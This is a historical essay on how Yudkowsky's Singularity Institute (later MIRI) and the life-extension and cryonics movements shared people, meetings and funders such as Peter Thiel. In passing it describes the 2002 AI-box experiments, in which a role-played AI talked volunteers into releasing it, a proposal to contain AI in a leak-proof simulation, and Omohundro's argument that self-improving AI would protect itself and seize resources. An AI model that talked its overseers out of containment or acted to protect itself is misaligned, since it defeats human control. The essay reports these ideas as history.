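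He posted version 1.0 to the Singularitarian and Extropians lists, among others, on 1 January 2000. Brian and Sabine Atkins had met through an Extropian mailing list. They founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and provided its initial funding, according to Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. This is the most direct link between the two movements so far. Without the Extropian lists, the donors might not have met each other, and Yudkowsky would have had a much harder time finding people who already knew about the Singularity.

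On its tax forms for 2000 to 2006, the institute gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" is surprising seven months after a plan that had warned against meddling. Charities fill in this form after the year it covers, so the wording on the 2000 form may date from 2001 and isn't evidence of what the founders intended in July 2000.

On 1 September 2000 Yudkowsky marked large parts of the *Plan* as obsolete because he had become more optimistic, not because he was worried. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and that a small private team might build one with fewer resources, without waiting for an industry to grow.

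The following April the institute obtained its tax exemption. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice by Yudkowsky on Foresight's website, described the institute's work as the analysis of seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity. He said the institute was starting to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects", but its long-term purpose was still to bring about the Singularity directly. It was trying to hasten AI and make it safe at the same time. Wikipedia dates the institute's turn to risk to 2005, but Yudkowsky's own writing had turned to risk about four years earlier.

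### How he stopped trusting intelligence

In a series of essays on Overcoming Bias in the autumn of 2008, Yudkowsky described how he changed his mind. He labeled his former selves by year, such as Eliezer-1997, and criticized them all harshly.

He recalls that at first he hardly thought of the machine's morals as a separate question. He assumed that nothing so intelligent would do something as stupid as wiping out humanity. When he described his project to a transhumanist list, people objected. Some said that morality is arbitrary, so a superintelligence would invent its own. Others said that everyone is selfish, so the machine would seize all the resources. Others wanted to upload humans first, or to have a second system watch the AI. He found answers to these objections, such as that human selfishness is a product of evolution and a mind that people design need not have it, and he concluded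 that he was right. In 2008 he saw that he had refuted some poor arguments for thinking AI dangerous and mistaken this for proof that it was safe.

Yudkowsky's doubts began with politics in 2000, according to his essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*. He hated the idea of people fighting over who would control the Singularity. His proof seemed to leave nobody a legitimate complaint, because it held that if anything is right, building the AI is right. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer the AI not to kill them even if life has no meaning. By his premises, ignoring that preference wouldn't be wrong if nothing is right. But this is what a villain would say, and he did not think of himself as one.

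The objection undermines the second step of the proof. He had dismissed the possibility that nothing is objectively worthwhile because no choice could matter if that were true. But people would still want things, and most of them would want to live. It is odd that an anti-deathist didn't notice this until 2000. He probably never considered that the machine might kill people because he thought of death as a problem it would solve.

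He did not yet give up the proof. He decided that the AI needed a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless, and this plan became Friendly AI. Looking back in 2008, he thought the plan had helped him mainly by giving him a "line of retreat". As long as all his hopes depended on the machine discovering morality by itself, he could not let himself doubt that it would. Once he had a fallback, he could admit a ten per cent chance of having been wrong, then twenty, and so on.

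He published the fallback in June 2001 as *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length paper. He argued that a designed mind will not hate us or rebel against us just because a human in its position would. It will not love us by default either, so its designers have to build in benevolence. He didn't want to use fixed rules, because programmers make mistakes, and a machine that follows its rules absolutely will follow the mistakes too. Instead, the AI should treat its stated goals as an approximation of what its makers were trying to express, and their words as evidence of what they meant. If a programmer then says "that isn't what I meant", the machine has a reason to accept the correction. Only eighteen months earlier, when he wrote the *Plan*, he had regarded every attempt to shape the AI's goals as meddling.

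The Extropians heard about it at once. Version 1.0 appeared on 15 June, a day after the institute's guidelines on the subject. The Extropians held their fifth conference that weekend, with a Saturday session called "Ensuring Friendly Super Intelligence". *Live from Extro-5*, a report in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, noted that the institute had drawn up guidelines and that superhuman AI should arrive within four decades, and added "let's hope they've got it right".

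Yudkowsky next gave up the third step of the proof, which assumed that a truth about morality would motivate any mind that understood it. He could find no reason to believe this. Timelines places the whole change between 2000 and 2003, and Yudkowsky calls the decisive part his "naturalistic awakening". He had thought of intelligence as something like wisdom, which brings good values with it, but he came to see it as the power to steer the world towards any given outcome. A chess program that gets stronger gets better at winning, but it doesn't start to question whether winning is worthwhile. Similarly, a superintelligence might understand perfectly well what people mean by "right" and still have no motive to do it.

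Yudkowsky was still comforted by the feeling that the world would not let things go so badly wrong. In *Beyond the Reach of God*, he describes how he got rid of it. He imagines a simulated universe with simple fixed rules and creatures that can suffer. If a good God watches over everything, he will alter the computer's transistors before the worst can happen. Without such a God, each moment follows from the one before according to the rules, however horrible the result. Yudkowsky thinks our universe has no such God. Nothing in physics prevents an AI project from killing everyone, and its programmers' good intentions make no difference to the outcome. This was uncomfortable to realise for someone who had planned to run a self-improving program on a rented supercomputer.

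He also doubted that an AI could be safely confined. In March and July 2002 he played an AI shut in a box, each time talking by text with a volunteer who had to decide whether to let it out. Both volunteers let it out. Two volunteers are a small sample, and he kept the conversations secret, but he had wanted to show that a person might fail to keep a clever machine locked up even when determined to do so. If people can fail in this way, the machine's goals have to be right before anyone turns it on.

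Yudkowsky tried to say which goals an AI should have in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a paper of May 2004 that he first called *Collective Volition*. Suppose Fred wants box A because he thinks there is a diamond in it, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend who knew this would give him box B, because Fred would ask for it if he knew what the friend knows. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI do the same for humanity. It should work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act only where those wishes agree. He did not claim to know how to build this, and he joked that the paper would be out of date by late June. People's wishes might not agree even after a great deal of thought, and the answer may depend on how the machine does the extrapolating. But the proposal made what matters depend on us, whereas in 1996 he had expected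 the machine to discover what mattered and us to learn it from the machine.

### What he remembered and what he wrote

The texts of the time support most of this story, but not all of it.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essays present his younger self as convinced that any superintelligence would do right, but he was less certain in the *Plan*. He hoped that whoever controlled the design would not do anything "blatantly suicidal", which implies that a designer could. He admitted that the engineers might make mistakes, but thought it would be worse to let politicians decide. He also wrote that it would be unethical to use people's hopes to persuade them "that there are no risks involved". So he had noticed the danger by January 2000, but he had judged it smaller than the danger of nanotechnology and didn't think anyone could reduce it much by interfering.

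The emphasis also differs. His 2008 account is mainly about philosophy, and describes a clever young man misled by his admiration for intelligence. The *Plan* devotes far more words to the race against nanotechnology than to philosophy. He wrote there, about which kind of Singularity we get, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all." He could have written this without believing that every superintelligence would be kind, as long as he believed the alternative was worse.

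A smaller discrepancy concerns computer hardware. In 2000 Yudkowsky devoted a section of the *Plan* to protecting the computer industry, partly to sustain Moore's Law, the steady doubling of what a chip can do. He later wrote on his website that the kind of Singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's Law.

The *Plan* is a better source than Yudkowsky's 2008 account for why the institute was in a hurry in 2000. That doesn't make the 2008 account dishonest. He was writing to teach readers how a clever person goes wrong, and the lesson works better if his younger self is completely wrong.

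### "We shall have to work faster"

Yudkowsky's younger brother Yehuda died on 1 November 2004, aged nineteen. On 18 November Yudkowsky (2004) wrote about the death to three transhumanist mailing lists, including SL4.

The letter is angry. He had grown up in a religious Jewish family, and he did not think the rabbis' consolations had helped his parents. He used to say that he had four living grandparents and intended to still have all four when the last star burned out. Now, he wrote, even a successful Singularity would come too late for someone he loved. He also converted deaths into time, at a rate of 150,000 a day. By that measure, the attack on the World Trade Center killed "half an hour", and all the cryonics organisations together had saved one minute. He estimated that twenty thousand people had died while he wrote the letter, which comes to a little over three hours.

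Yehuda could not be cryopreserved because nobody identified his body for three days. Yudkowsky told readers to talk to their families about cryonics if they had been putting it off.

He then asked indirectly for donations. The Jewish mourning custom he approved of was giving to charity in the dead person's name, and he gave $1,800 to the Singularity Institute, "because this has gone on long enough". He suggested that anyone who objected to the institute consider Aubrey de Grey's Methuselah Foundation instead. He regarded both as anti-death charities, so a mourner could reasonably choose either. The document shows plainly that he saw AI and the biology of ageing as two ways to pursue the same goal.

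Yudkowsky's colleague Michael Wilson had responded to the news with "We shall have to work faster." Yudkowsky quoted this and said that only similar condolences were welcome. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, agreed with Wilson, while Kwame Porter-Robinson preferred to say that they would have to work smarter. Broderick had written *The Spike*, a book about the Singularity, and Yudkowsky had wondered in his 1998 post what would become of his little brother, who was growing up with a copy.

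Some of the longer replies show what people on these lists expected from AI. Marc Geddes had recently urged Yudkowsky to hurry because he was feeling the first signs of ageing. He wanted transhumanists to support biological life extension in the short term and Friendly AI in the longer term, and he also warned that we might all be wiped out. Giulio Prisco called the institute Yudkowsky's "own battle against death". Ben Goertzel thought death might conceivably be solved in seven or eight years, and probably within thirty, by 2034. Michael Dickey also wanted to bring back people who were already dead. One correspondent, a cryonicist, was appalled at how few Extropians had signed up to be frozen, so we shouldn't assume that everybody on the lists had a contract with Alcor.

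Yudkowsky published the replies with some editing and had told people which condolences he wanted, so they are not a fair sample of opinion, but they do show that the appeal raised money. He printed records of six gifts to the institute from five people, all made between that November and the following January, totaling $2,052. That is about what two members of the Methuselah Foundation's Three Hundred together pledged each year. The largest gift, $1,000 from Christopher Healey, was dedicated to Yehuda "and the other 11,699,999 who have died since". Healey had evidently multiplied 150,000 deaths a day by 78 days.

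### The same goal and a different risk

The letter came three years after *Creating Friendly AI*, so Yudkowsky urgently wanted to end death at a time when he already believed that a badly designed superintelligence would kill everyone. In January 2002, between the two, he asked in *Singularity Fun Theory* whether people would have to alter their own minds to avoid being bored by eternal life, for example by learning to enjoy a thousand years of carving table legs. He argued that they would not. Bernard Williams had raised the same worry about boredom, which interests mainly people who expect to live that long.

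What he had revised was his estimate of the risk, and a rule he had set out in the *Plan* shows how much depended on it. To judge an action, he wrote, list the possible futures, multiply the probability of each by its value, and add up the results. In his illustration one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30 per cent and to the Singularity with 50 per cent. Another leads to war with 20 per cent and to the Singularity with 45 per cent. If the Singularity is worth +1, war is worth −1 and everything else is worth nothing, the actions score

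0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 and 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25,

so the second is better, although it makes the Singularity less likely. The rule was never reckless in itself. The trouble was that he had entered the Singularity as a single outcome with a single, very high value. Suppose instead that half of all superintelligences would kill everyone, which is also worth −1. Then a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence contributes 0.25 − 0.25, or nothing at all, and the first action falls from 0.20 to −0.30. The half is invented for the example, and Yudkowsky said that he never did the arithmetic himself. But splitting that one entry in two is enough to turn a reason for haste into a reason for getting the design right first.

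New Statesman (2025) describes him as having "dramatically changed his mind" since the early 2000s. He did change his mind about the danger, but the description misleadingly suggests that his purpose changed too.

It also explains how he could welcome the words "work faster" in 2004. He still wanted his own institute to build the machine. In April 2003 he had told SL4 that it needed an executive director and extremely bright programmers, whom he hoped to attract with a book on rationality. Work on the Flare language, which was meant to spur a whole industry, ended the same year. Working faster now meant solving the problem of the machine's goals sooner, and he could want that without wanting other people's AI to arrive earlier. His hatred of death was a reason to hurry both before and after he changed his mind, though it didn't determine which work he should hurry.

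## How far did the two causes share people and meetings?

The Singularity Institute already had a committed life-extensionist on its staff when Yudkowsky wrote about his brother's death in November 2004. According to Timelines, Michael Anissimov became its advocacy director on 7 April 2004. He had been a founding director of the Immortality Institute, a volunteer group that Bruce Klein started in 2002 to "conquer the blight of involuntary death". Anissimov became the Singularity Institute's media director in early 2009 and left in January 2013, the month it became MIRI.

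Anissimov thought most immortalists were funding the wrong work. His reasons appear in *Michael Anissimov*, an adviser biography on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. He argued that a disaster that killed everyone would make all therapies for ageing worthless. He added that companies and governments have strong motives to develop those therapies anyway, whereas people tend to leave preventing disasters to somebody else. He concluded that immortalists should put their money into reducing existential risk, even if they thought a disaster extremely unlikely.

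This appeal to self-interest is clever, but it depends heavily on the word "anyway". A cure that the market produces in 2090 would not help someone who was fifty in 2005, and de Grey didn't expect the market to produce one soon. In Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Aubrey de Grey*, he complains that gerontologists' curiosity-driven habits are ill suited to turning findings into treatments. If he was right, older donors had good reason to ignore Anissimov. The argument is stronger for young people and cryonicists, who can wait longer for a cure.

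### A book and a conference

In 2004 members of Klein's Immortality Institute published *The Scientific Conquest of Death*, a collection of eighteen essays. Half are about science, including the biology of ageing, stem cells, medical nanotechnology and cryonics. Among them are an essay by Ray Kurzweil on redesigning the human body and a reprint of Minsky's essay on robots. The other half are about whether anyone should want a very long life. Max More argued that such lives need not overcrowd the planet, and Marc Geddes, who that year urged Yudkowsky to hurry, wrote an introduction to immortalist morality.

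The editors thanked Anissimov for his help and credited Nick Bostrom with inspiring a closing list of reasons to go on living. Reason, who recruited for the Three Hundred, helped with the editing.

Judging by their titles, none of the book's eighteen essays is about the danger of AI. Kurzweil and Minsky appear as people who might help to end death. The book is good evidence that life-extensionists admired AI researchers, but it gives little evidence that they feared what those researchers might build.

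On 5 November 2005 the Immortality Institute held its first conference, at Georgia Tech in Atlanta. Fight Aging!'s *Video From the Immortality Institute Conference* (2005) puts the attendance at 150 and calls de Grey the most prominent speaker. The organisers announced the first million-dollar gift towards the prize for long-lived mice. Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur, spoke on the legal rights of conscious computers, and IEET's *Hughes, Rothblatt and de Grey slides online from Immortality conference in Atlanta* (2006) offered her slides alongside de Grey's on ageing.

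According to Timelines, the Singularity Institute presented its case on AI and existential risk at the conference. It gave similar presentations that year at Stanford and at the Terasem Foundation, which Rothblatt had started. The institute had moved from the Atlanta area to California nine months earlier, so some of the audience may already have known its staff. Two of the three audiences it addressed that year were people who hoped to escape death, though one talk at a one-day meeting is a small connection.

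### Posts on both sides

De Grey trained as a computer scientist and worked on AI software before he took up biology. Edge's *Aubrey de Grey* describes him as chairman and chief science officer of the Methuselah Foundation. According to an undated Lifeboat Foundation biography, he also sat on the scientific advisory boards of the Singularity Institute, Alcor and the Foresight Institute. The biography uses the Singularity Institute's old name, so he probably joined that board before 2013. He sat on eight such boards in all, so he may have done very little for any of them.

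Another of the eight was that of Biomind, a company that used AI to analyse biological data. Ben Goertzel ran it, and Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel* also lists him as director of research at the Singularity Institute, a title he held from 2007 to 2010. According to a biography he wrote himself, which is reproduced in LittleSis' *Ben Goertzel has/had a position (Advisor) at Singularity*, by mid-2011 he was advising both the Singularity Institute and Genescient, a biopharmaceutical company whose chairman lectured on breeding for longevity.

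Goertzel links life extension to AI research much more clearly than to concern about AI risk, though on paper he has one of the strongest claims to have served both causes. His work at the institute was limited to OpenCog, an open project to build a general AI, and he publicly rejected Yudkowsky's view that such a machine would be dangerous by default.

The same is true of Kurzweil. Zimmer's *Can You Live Forever?* calls him a director of the Singularity Institute. He and the doctor Terry Grossman also wrote *Transcend*, a book of health advice for people who hope, as Drexler and de Grey did, to live until better therapies arrive. De Grey read the manuscript of an earlier book by Kurzweil and Grossman. Kurzweil expected to merge with the machines, and he was far more optimistic about them than Yudkowsky was by then.

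Michael Vassar, president of the Singularity Institute from 2009, left in 2012 to found MetaMed, a company that gave sick people personalised medical advice, which can hardly be called life extension. It is harder to show that Tyler Emerson, who ran the institute from March 2004 until early 2009, held a post in a life-extension organisation, or that Klein held one on the AI side.

Of the seven, only Anissimov clearly had a job in each cause and argued publicly that AI risk should come first. Some of the others lent their names or shared a platform, and their reasons for being interested in AI varied widely.

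### The Singularity Summits

The largest regular meeting place was the Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute founded with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The first took place at Stanford on 13 May 2006. Later ones alternated between the San Francisco Bay Area and New York and regularly drew more than 800 people. Myers (2009) reported in *Machine Intelligence* that a weekend ticket cost $498 in 2009.

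MIRI's *Singularity Summit* has 148 talks, panels and introductions from the seven years. The table sorts them by title. A talk is in the AI-risk column if its title refers to danger, to making AI friendly, beneficial or obedient, or to shaping the intelligence explosion.

| Year | Items | AI risk | Ageing or immortality | Brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2007 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
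| 2008 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2009 | 31 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2010 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2011 | 24 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2012 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 148 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

By this count, about 6 per cent of the items were on AI risk and about 3 per cent on ageing. Neither cryonics nor brain preservation appears in any of the titles. A broader count could add three talks to those on ageing: one on mice that regenerate tissue, one on regenerative medicine and one on the boundary between life and death. The other 130 items covered subjects such as robot cars, quantum computing and the history of violence, so most of what people heard at a Summit concerned neither cause.

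Titles are a crude guide to what the talks covered. Stephen Omohundro's 2007 talk on the nature of self-improving AI isn't in the AI-risk column, but he argued in it that such a machine would tend to protect itself and acquire resources whatever its goals were. The list is also incomplete because it consists mostly of recordings. Andy Ross's collection of press reports, *Singularity Summit 2009*, has that year's full programme, including a talk on DNA that MIRI leaves out.

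The two causes overlapped most at that 2009 meeting in New York. De Grey spoke on the "Methuselarity", his name for the point at which therapies for ageing improve faster than people age, and compared it with the Singularity. He then joined Yudkowsky and Thiel on a panel about changing the world. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute warned that an AI with goals unlike ours might compete with us for resources. Thiel asked the audience to vote on which of seven futures worried them most, including robots killing everyone and the Singularity taking too long to happen.

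The neuroscientist Randal Koene thought life extension did not go far enough, because a person who never aged would still face accidents, scarce resources and the limits of a human brain. He wanted to upload minds instead. In one talk, the philosopher David Chalmers discussed both the danger of AI and the hope of surviving through uploading. He suggested evolving AI inside a "leak-proof" simulated world so that it could not find out about us and escape. He also asked whether an uploaded copy of a person would still be that person. He thought replacing the brain one neuron at a time was the safest way to survive, but that even a mind rebuilt after death from whatever records were left might be good enough.

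Zimmer, who had come as a sceptic, watched the audience applaud Kurzweil fiercely while swine flu spread through the city. Scientists had by then sequenced the complete genomes of 4,087 flu viruses, yet New Yorkers could do little except wash their hands and wait for a vaccine. Kurzweil had predicted in 1999 that bioengineered treatments would greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease within ten years, but they had not. Zimmer thought this was because scientific understanding does not keep pace with computing power.

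Some of the younger speakers later became important in one field or the other. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind, spoke at the 2010 Summit, where they met Thiel. A 2012 session for young recipients of Thiel's fellowships included Laura Deming, who founded a venture fund for longevity companies, and Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a training organisation that Kurzweil had helped found. Joshua Fox, a supporter of the institute, welcomed the sale because he thought the event was "always off-topic" for it, and the count supports his view. The sale, and the institute's change of name to MIRI a few weeks later, separated it from the broader futurist public, among whom life-extensionists were common.

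### The Future of Humanity Institute

In Oxford, people interested in life extension and people interested in AI risk shared an office. In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave the university more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. According to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, this seed grant was enough for a few people for three years. Bostrom had heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, a philosopher interested in human enhancement. Martin wanted to fund research on the future in general, so his gift shouldn't count as life-extension money.

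Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom knew from the Extropians, started work in January 2006. The two men lodged in the house of Derek Parfit, the moral philosopher whose work on future people underlies much of the later argument about existential risk.

In its early years the institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. It took part in a European project on improving cognition and held a workshop that led to Sandberg and Bostrom's technical roadmap for copying a brain into a computer. It also studied disasters. Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), to which Yudkowsky contributed two chapters, and the two later wrote a paper together. Drexler also joined the staff.

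In the early 2010s, as machine learning began to advance quickly, the researchers wound down most of their work on enhancement. Bostrom had been writing a book about catastrophic risks in general, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after nineteen years. Ough relied heavily on interviews with former staff, who were fond of the institute. In *FHI Final Report*, Sandberg (2024) calls his history an "epitaph" and admits that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Even so, people who first wanted to improve human beings clearly turned to the danger from AI within about ten years.

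Some AI-risk researchers still hoped to avoid death. UPI (2013) reported in June of that year that Bostrom and Sandberg had agreed to pay an American company to freeze their heads when they died. Their colleague Stuart Armstrong had chosen to have his whole body frozen. UPI put the price of whole-body freezing at $200,000 or more and The Independent at up to £130,000, about the same sum. It is remarkable that three lead researchers at one small institute had chosen to be frozen, since the cryonics provider Alcor had fewer than two thousand members even ten years later.

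These were private arrangements, and UPI noted that nobody at the Oxford Martin School, which included the institute, did research on cryonics. But Sandberg's interest was partly professional. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *BPF Advisory Board* lists him as an adviser alongside the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and David Dalrymple, who later ran an AI safety programme for a British government agency. Sandberg also advised the Victoria and Albert Museum on an exhibition about the future, and the museum's *Cryonics* discusses him beside a photograph of an Alcor alert bracelet.

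### Death on LessWrong

Yudkowsky and Hanson had both argued for cryonics on Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky continued to write about it on LessWrong, which he started in 2009. His essays on death make a fairly complete case, covering why death is bad and what practical steps a reader should take in response.

Yudkowsky begins *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (2007) with examples that nobody disputes. It is good to pull a six-year-old off the railway tracks, and it is good to cure a sick person of forty-five. But many people become uneasy if the patient is ninety-five and the treatment would keep him healthy until a hundred and fifty. Yudkowsky asks where the cut-off is supposed to come from. He thinks anyone who wants an exception for the old has to defend it, because the rule that life is good at every age is simpler without one.

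The argument does shift the burden of proof, but simplicity is a weak guide to ethics, as Yudkowsky insisted when he wrote about AI. He warned that human values are complicated and that a machine built around any simple statement of them would go badly wrong. A critic could fairly ask why simplicity should be a better guide to the ethics of death.

In *Timeless Identity* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky considers whether a revived cryonics patient would be the same person. He argues from quantum physics that particles of the same kind have no individual identity, so a person can't consist of particular atoms. For the person to survive, the pattern has to survive. This answers the worry that a repaired or copied brain would be an impostor because it was made of the wrong material. Cryonics depends on whether freezing preserves the pattern, which the argument doesn't show.

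Later that year, in *You Only Live Twice*, he urged readers to sign up for cryonics and pointed out that the insurance costs young people little. In *Normal Cryonics* (2010) he described a gathering of young cryonicists, some of whose parents had signed them up as children. He was moved by how ordinary these families seemed, and wrote that any reader who did not enrol their children was "a lousy parent".

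Yudkowsky reached far more people with a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which appeared in instalments between 28 February 2010 and 14 March 2015. In J. K. Rowling's books, wise characters accept death and the villain flees from it. Yudkowsky's Harry, raised by an Oxford professor, thinks the wise characters have accepted something monstrous. He argues against Dumbledore by mathematical induction. He wants to live one more day, and tomorrow he will still want to live one more day, so he wants to live forever. Strictly, the argument shows only that he wants to live for any finite number of days. Bernard Williams, who thought an endless life would become boring, would have rejected the second premise.

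Harry later realises that the Dementors, the creatures that guard the wizards' prison, are embodiments of death, and he destroys one by thinking of a future in which people have defeated it. Prophecies suggest that Harry may destroy the world, and near the end he has to swear a magical vow not to risk doing so. The vow later restrains him when his hurry to end death would have made him careless. Yudkowsky had gone through the same change from haste to caution between 2000 and 2003. The novel is probably the most widely read account of the two ideas together.

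Timelines credits the novel with introducing several of MIRI's larger donors to the institute. In the 2023 survey of LessWrong readers, 28.5 per cent of those who said how they had found the site named the novel, more than named any other route.

### How many readers signed up?

LessWrong's organisers have run such surveys in most years since 2009. The standard question about cryonics asks how likely it is that an average person frozen today will one day return to life, if no global catastrophe destroys civilisation first. In 2014, when about 1,500 people took the survey, the most common answer was 10 per cent. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey* reports that respondents over 26, the median age, gave a median of 7 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent, so a minority of optimists must have pulled the mean up.

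About 1,200 people took the 2012 survey. Roughly a sixth of the long-standing members had signed up for cryonics, compared with none of the newcomers, yet the long-standing members thought it less likely to work. Gwern, in *LessWrong and cryonics*, calls this surprising, since one would expect belief and enrolment to rise together. One likely explanation is that the decision depends as much on how much people want a longer life as on the odds of getting it. Somebody who values an extra thousand years highly enough will pay a few hundred dollars a year for a 5 per cent chance of them. Newcomers had also had less time to do the paperwork, and had fewer friends who had done it.

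The share was much lower among Less Wrong readers as a whole. In 2016, 47 of 2,565 respondents, or 1.8 per cent, had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the forms, according to Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*. Of the 1,766 people who answered a question about what annoyed them, 252 named the site's enthusiasm for cryonics.

In 2021 readers of *Astral Codex Ten*, a blog many rationalists read, answered a separate survey on preserving the dead, *ACX 2021 survey*. In it, 1,140 people (44.7 per cent) had not signed up to be preserved and did not intend to, and another 16.9 per cent were unsure or had never thought about it. The survey's author admitted favouring the practice and warned that this had affected the work.

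*Cryonics p(success) estimates are only weakly associated with…* reports results from the 2023 LessWrong survey, which had 558 respondents. The median estimate of the chance that cryonics would succeed was 17.5 per cent among people who had signed up, 10 per cent among those considering it and 5 per cent among those not interested. It was highest, at 30 per cent, among those who were "cryocrastinating", the community's word for meaning to sign up and never getting round to it. A high estimate is therefore a poor sign of whether somebody will sign up.

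The organisers also ask how likely it is that someone alive today will live to 1,000. Some respondents in 2024 were unsure whether a mind uploaded to a computer would count, so the answers are hard to interpret as opinions about medicine.

Respondents chose whether to answer, and cryonics enthusiasts may have been more willing to fill in a long form, so the surveys can't give the true share of LessWrong readers who have signed up. They do allow a cautious lower bound. Suppose that LessWrong had 100,000 readers in 2016, a figure invented for the example, and that the only ones signed up were the 47 who said so in the survey. That is about one reader in 2,100. Even if all of the world's roughly 2,500 cryonicists had been American, they would have made up about one American in 130,000, so the rate among readers would still have been about sixty times as high. The surveys are good evidence that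 cryonics was unusually common among rationalists, but also that most of them never signed up.

### Later crossings

A few people have continued to work in both fields. Mati Roy was interim chief executive of Critical Care Research, which studied deep cooling for emergency medicine and cryonics, at some point between 2019 and 2022. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, in 2022 Roy also coordinated operations for a programme that trains researchers in AI alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Alexey Turchin has written books on existential risk and has worked since 2010 for a life-extension foundation in Moscow. According to Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin*, he also founded a company that collects data about people in the hope of bringing them back to life.

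Recent meetings are weaker evidence of a link. Vitalist Bay, a longevity gathering in 2025, included sessions on policy and advocacy. The Rational Argumentator describes a talk there by Gennady Stolyarov of the US Transhumanist Party, who wanted his party to become a lasting core for the movement. Transhumanists and life-extensionists still meet, as they did on the Extropians list, but this doesn't show that people working on AI risk still meet with them.

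## What did Peter Thiel fund, and why did he turn against AI-risk work?

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and helped to start the Singularity Summits, gave money to both life extension and AI-risk work for about a decade. He became interested in ageing first. In 2004, newly rich from the sale of PayPal to eBay, he met a group of unorthodox scientists and asked how he might do some good with his money. According to *Tech Titans' Latest Project* (Cha, 2015), the group included Aubrey de Grey and Cynthia Kenyon, a biologist who had doubled the lifespan of a roundworm by disabling a single gene.

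Thiel met Yudkowsky the following year at a dinner of the Foresight Institute, the organisation that grew out of Drexler's book on nanotechnology. He was already interested in ageing, so the AI-risk people can't have given him that interest. Twenty years later he told a private audience in San Francisco that the Antichrist of our century would be someone like Yudkowsky.

### Two streams of money

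Thiel liked to give through matching pledges, promising to add to other people's gifts up to a limit. The table lists his dated gifts and pledges to life extension and AI-risk work side by side.

| When | Singularity Institute (MIRI from 2013) | Research on ageing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Match of $100,000 | |
| September 2006 | | Pledge of $500,000 over three years, plus a match of up to $3 million by the end of 2009 |
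| 2007 | $125,000 | Pledge still open |
| 2010 | About $250,000 | |
| December 2010 | Match for guests at a donor event | Same offer for the SENS Research Foundation |
| Winter 2013–14 | Match of $250,000 | |
| Winter 2014–15 | Match of $100,000, probably his | |
| All years | $1,627,000 | Unclear |

Timelines dates the first match for the institute to the two months from 20 December 2005. In May 2007, Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported the next one, a $400,000 matching challenge "backed by" Thiel. But *SIAI* (2011), a study of the institute's tax filings, lists $125,000 from him that year. Other donors may have put up part of the matching money, or he may have paid some of it later. Either way, the size of a challenge is a poor guide to what Thiel gave. The institute promoted the 2007 challenge with a ten-minute video that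 included de Grey, so a campaigner against ageing was helping to raise money for AI research.

MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation but doesn't give years. The dated gifts in the table add up to $725,000, or $825,000 if Thiel funded the last match. Roughly half the money therefore has no date, so he may have given in years for which the table shows no gift.

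Journalists described the ageing pledge badly. VentureBeat reported that he was investing $3.5 million, as if the whole sum were certain. Two years later the magazine *Reason*, in an introduction to an interview with him, called the whole sum a matching grant. Fight Aging!'s *Peter Thiel Gives Us All a $6 Million Challenge* gives the actual terms. Thiel would pay $500,000 outright over three years for pilot projects to test de Grey's approach. He would also add 50 cents to every dollar that anyone else gave to the Methuselah Foundation for SENS research before the end of 2009, up to $3 million. If other donors gave *D* dollars, he owed

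$500,000 + *D*/2,

and he owed the full $3.5 million only if *D* reached $6 million. If the others gave $2 million, for example, Thiel would pay $1.5 million. For the pledge to cost him more than everything he ever gave MIRI, they had to give about $2.3 million.

It is unclear how much Thiel eventually paid. In the couple of years before his pledge, the foundation had raised a little over $3.5 million for the mouse prize and research combined, counting pledges rather than cash. Members of the Three Hundred, for instance, were paying their pledges over 25 years. Raising $6 million in three years for SENS alone would have required much faster fundraising, so there is some reason to doubt that donors gave enough to draw the full match.

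The Methuselah Foundation launched in 2003, three years before Thiel's pledge and before his dinner with de Grey, though some accounts also wrongly credit the pledge with starting it. In 2006, Fight Aging! thanked the foundation's volunteers for having built it up at their own expense.

Thiel offered MIRI much more generous terms than he offered the opponents of ageing, whom he asked to raise two dollars for each of his. In the winter of 2013–14, according to MIRI, he matched ordinary donations one for one and gave three dollars for every dollar from people who had never given $5,000 before and now did. MIRI did not expect to reach the $250,000 limit on his matching money without many such donors, but it did reach it. If every donation had qualified for the better rate, the other donors would have needed to give only about $83,000. Thiel may have thought that MIRI would struggle to find donors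 on harder terms. He may also have been keener to broaden its support, since by then he knew how few people were paying for it.

### How much the institute depended on him

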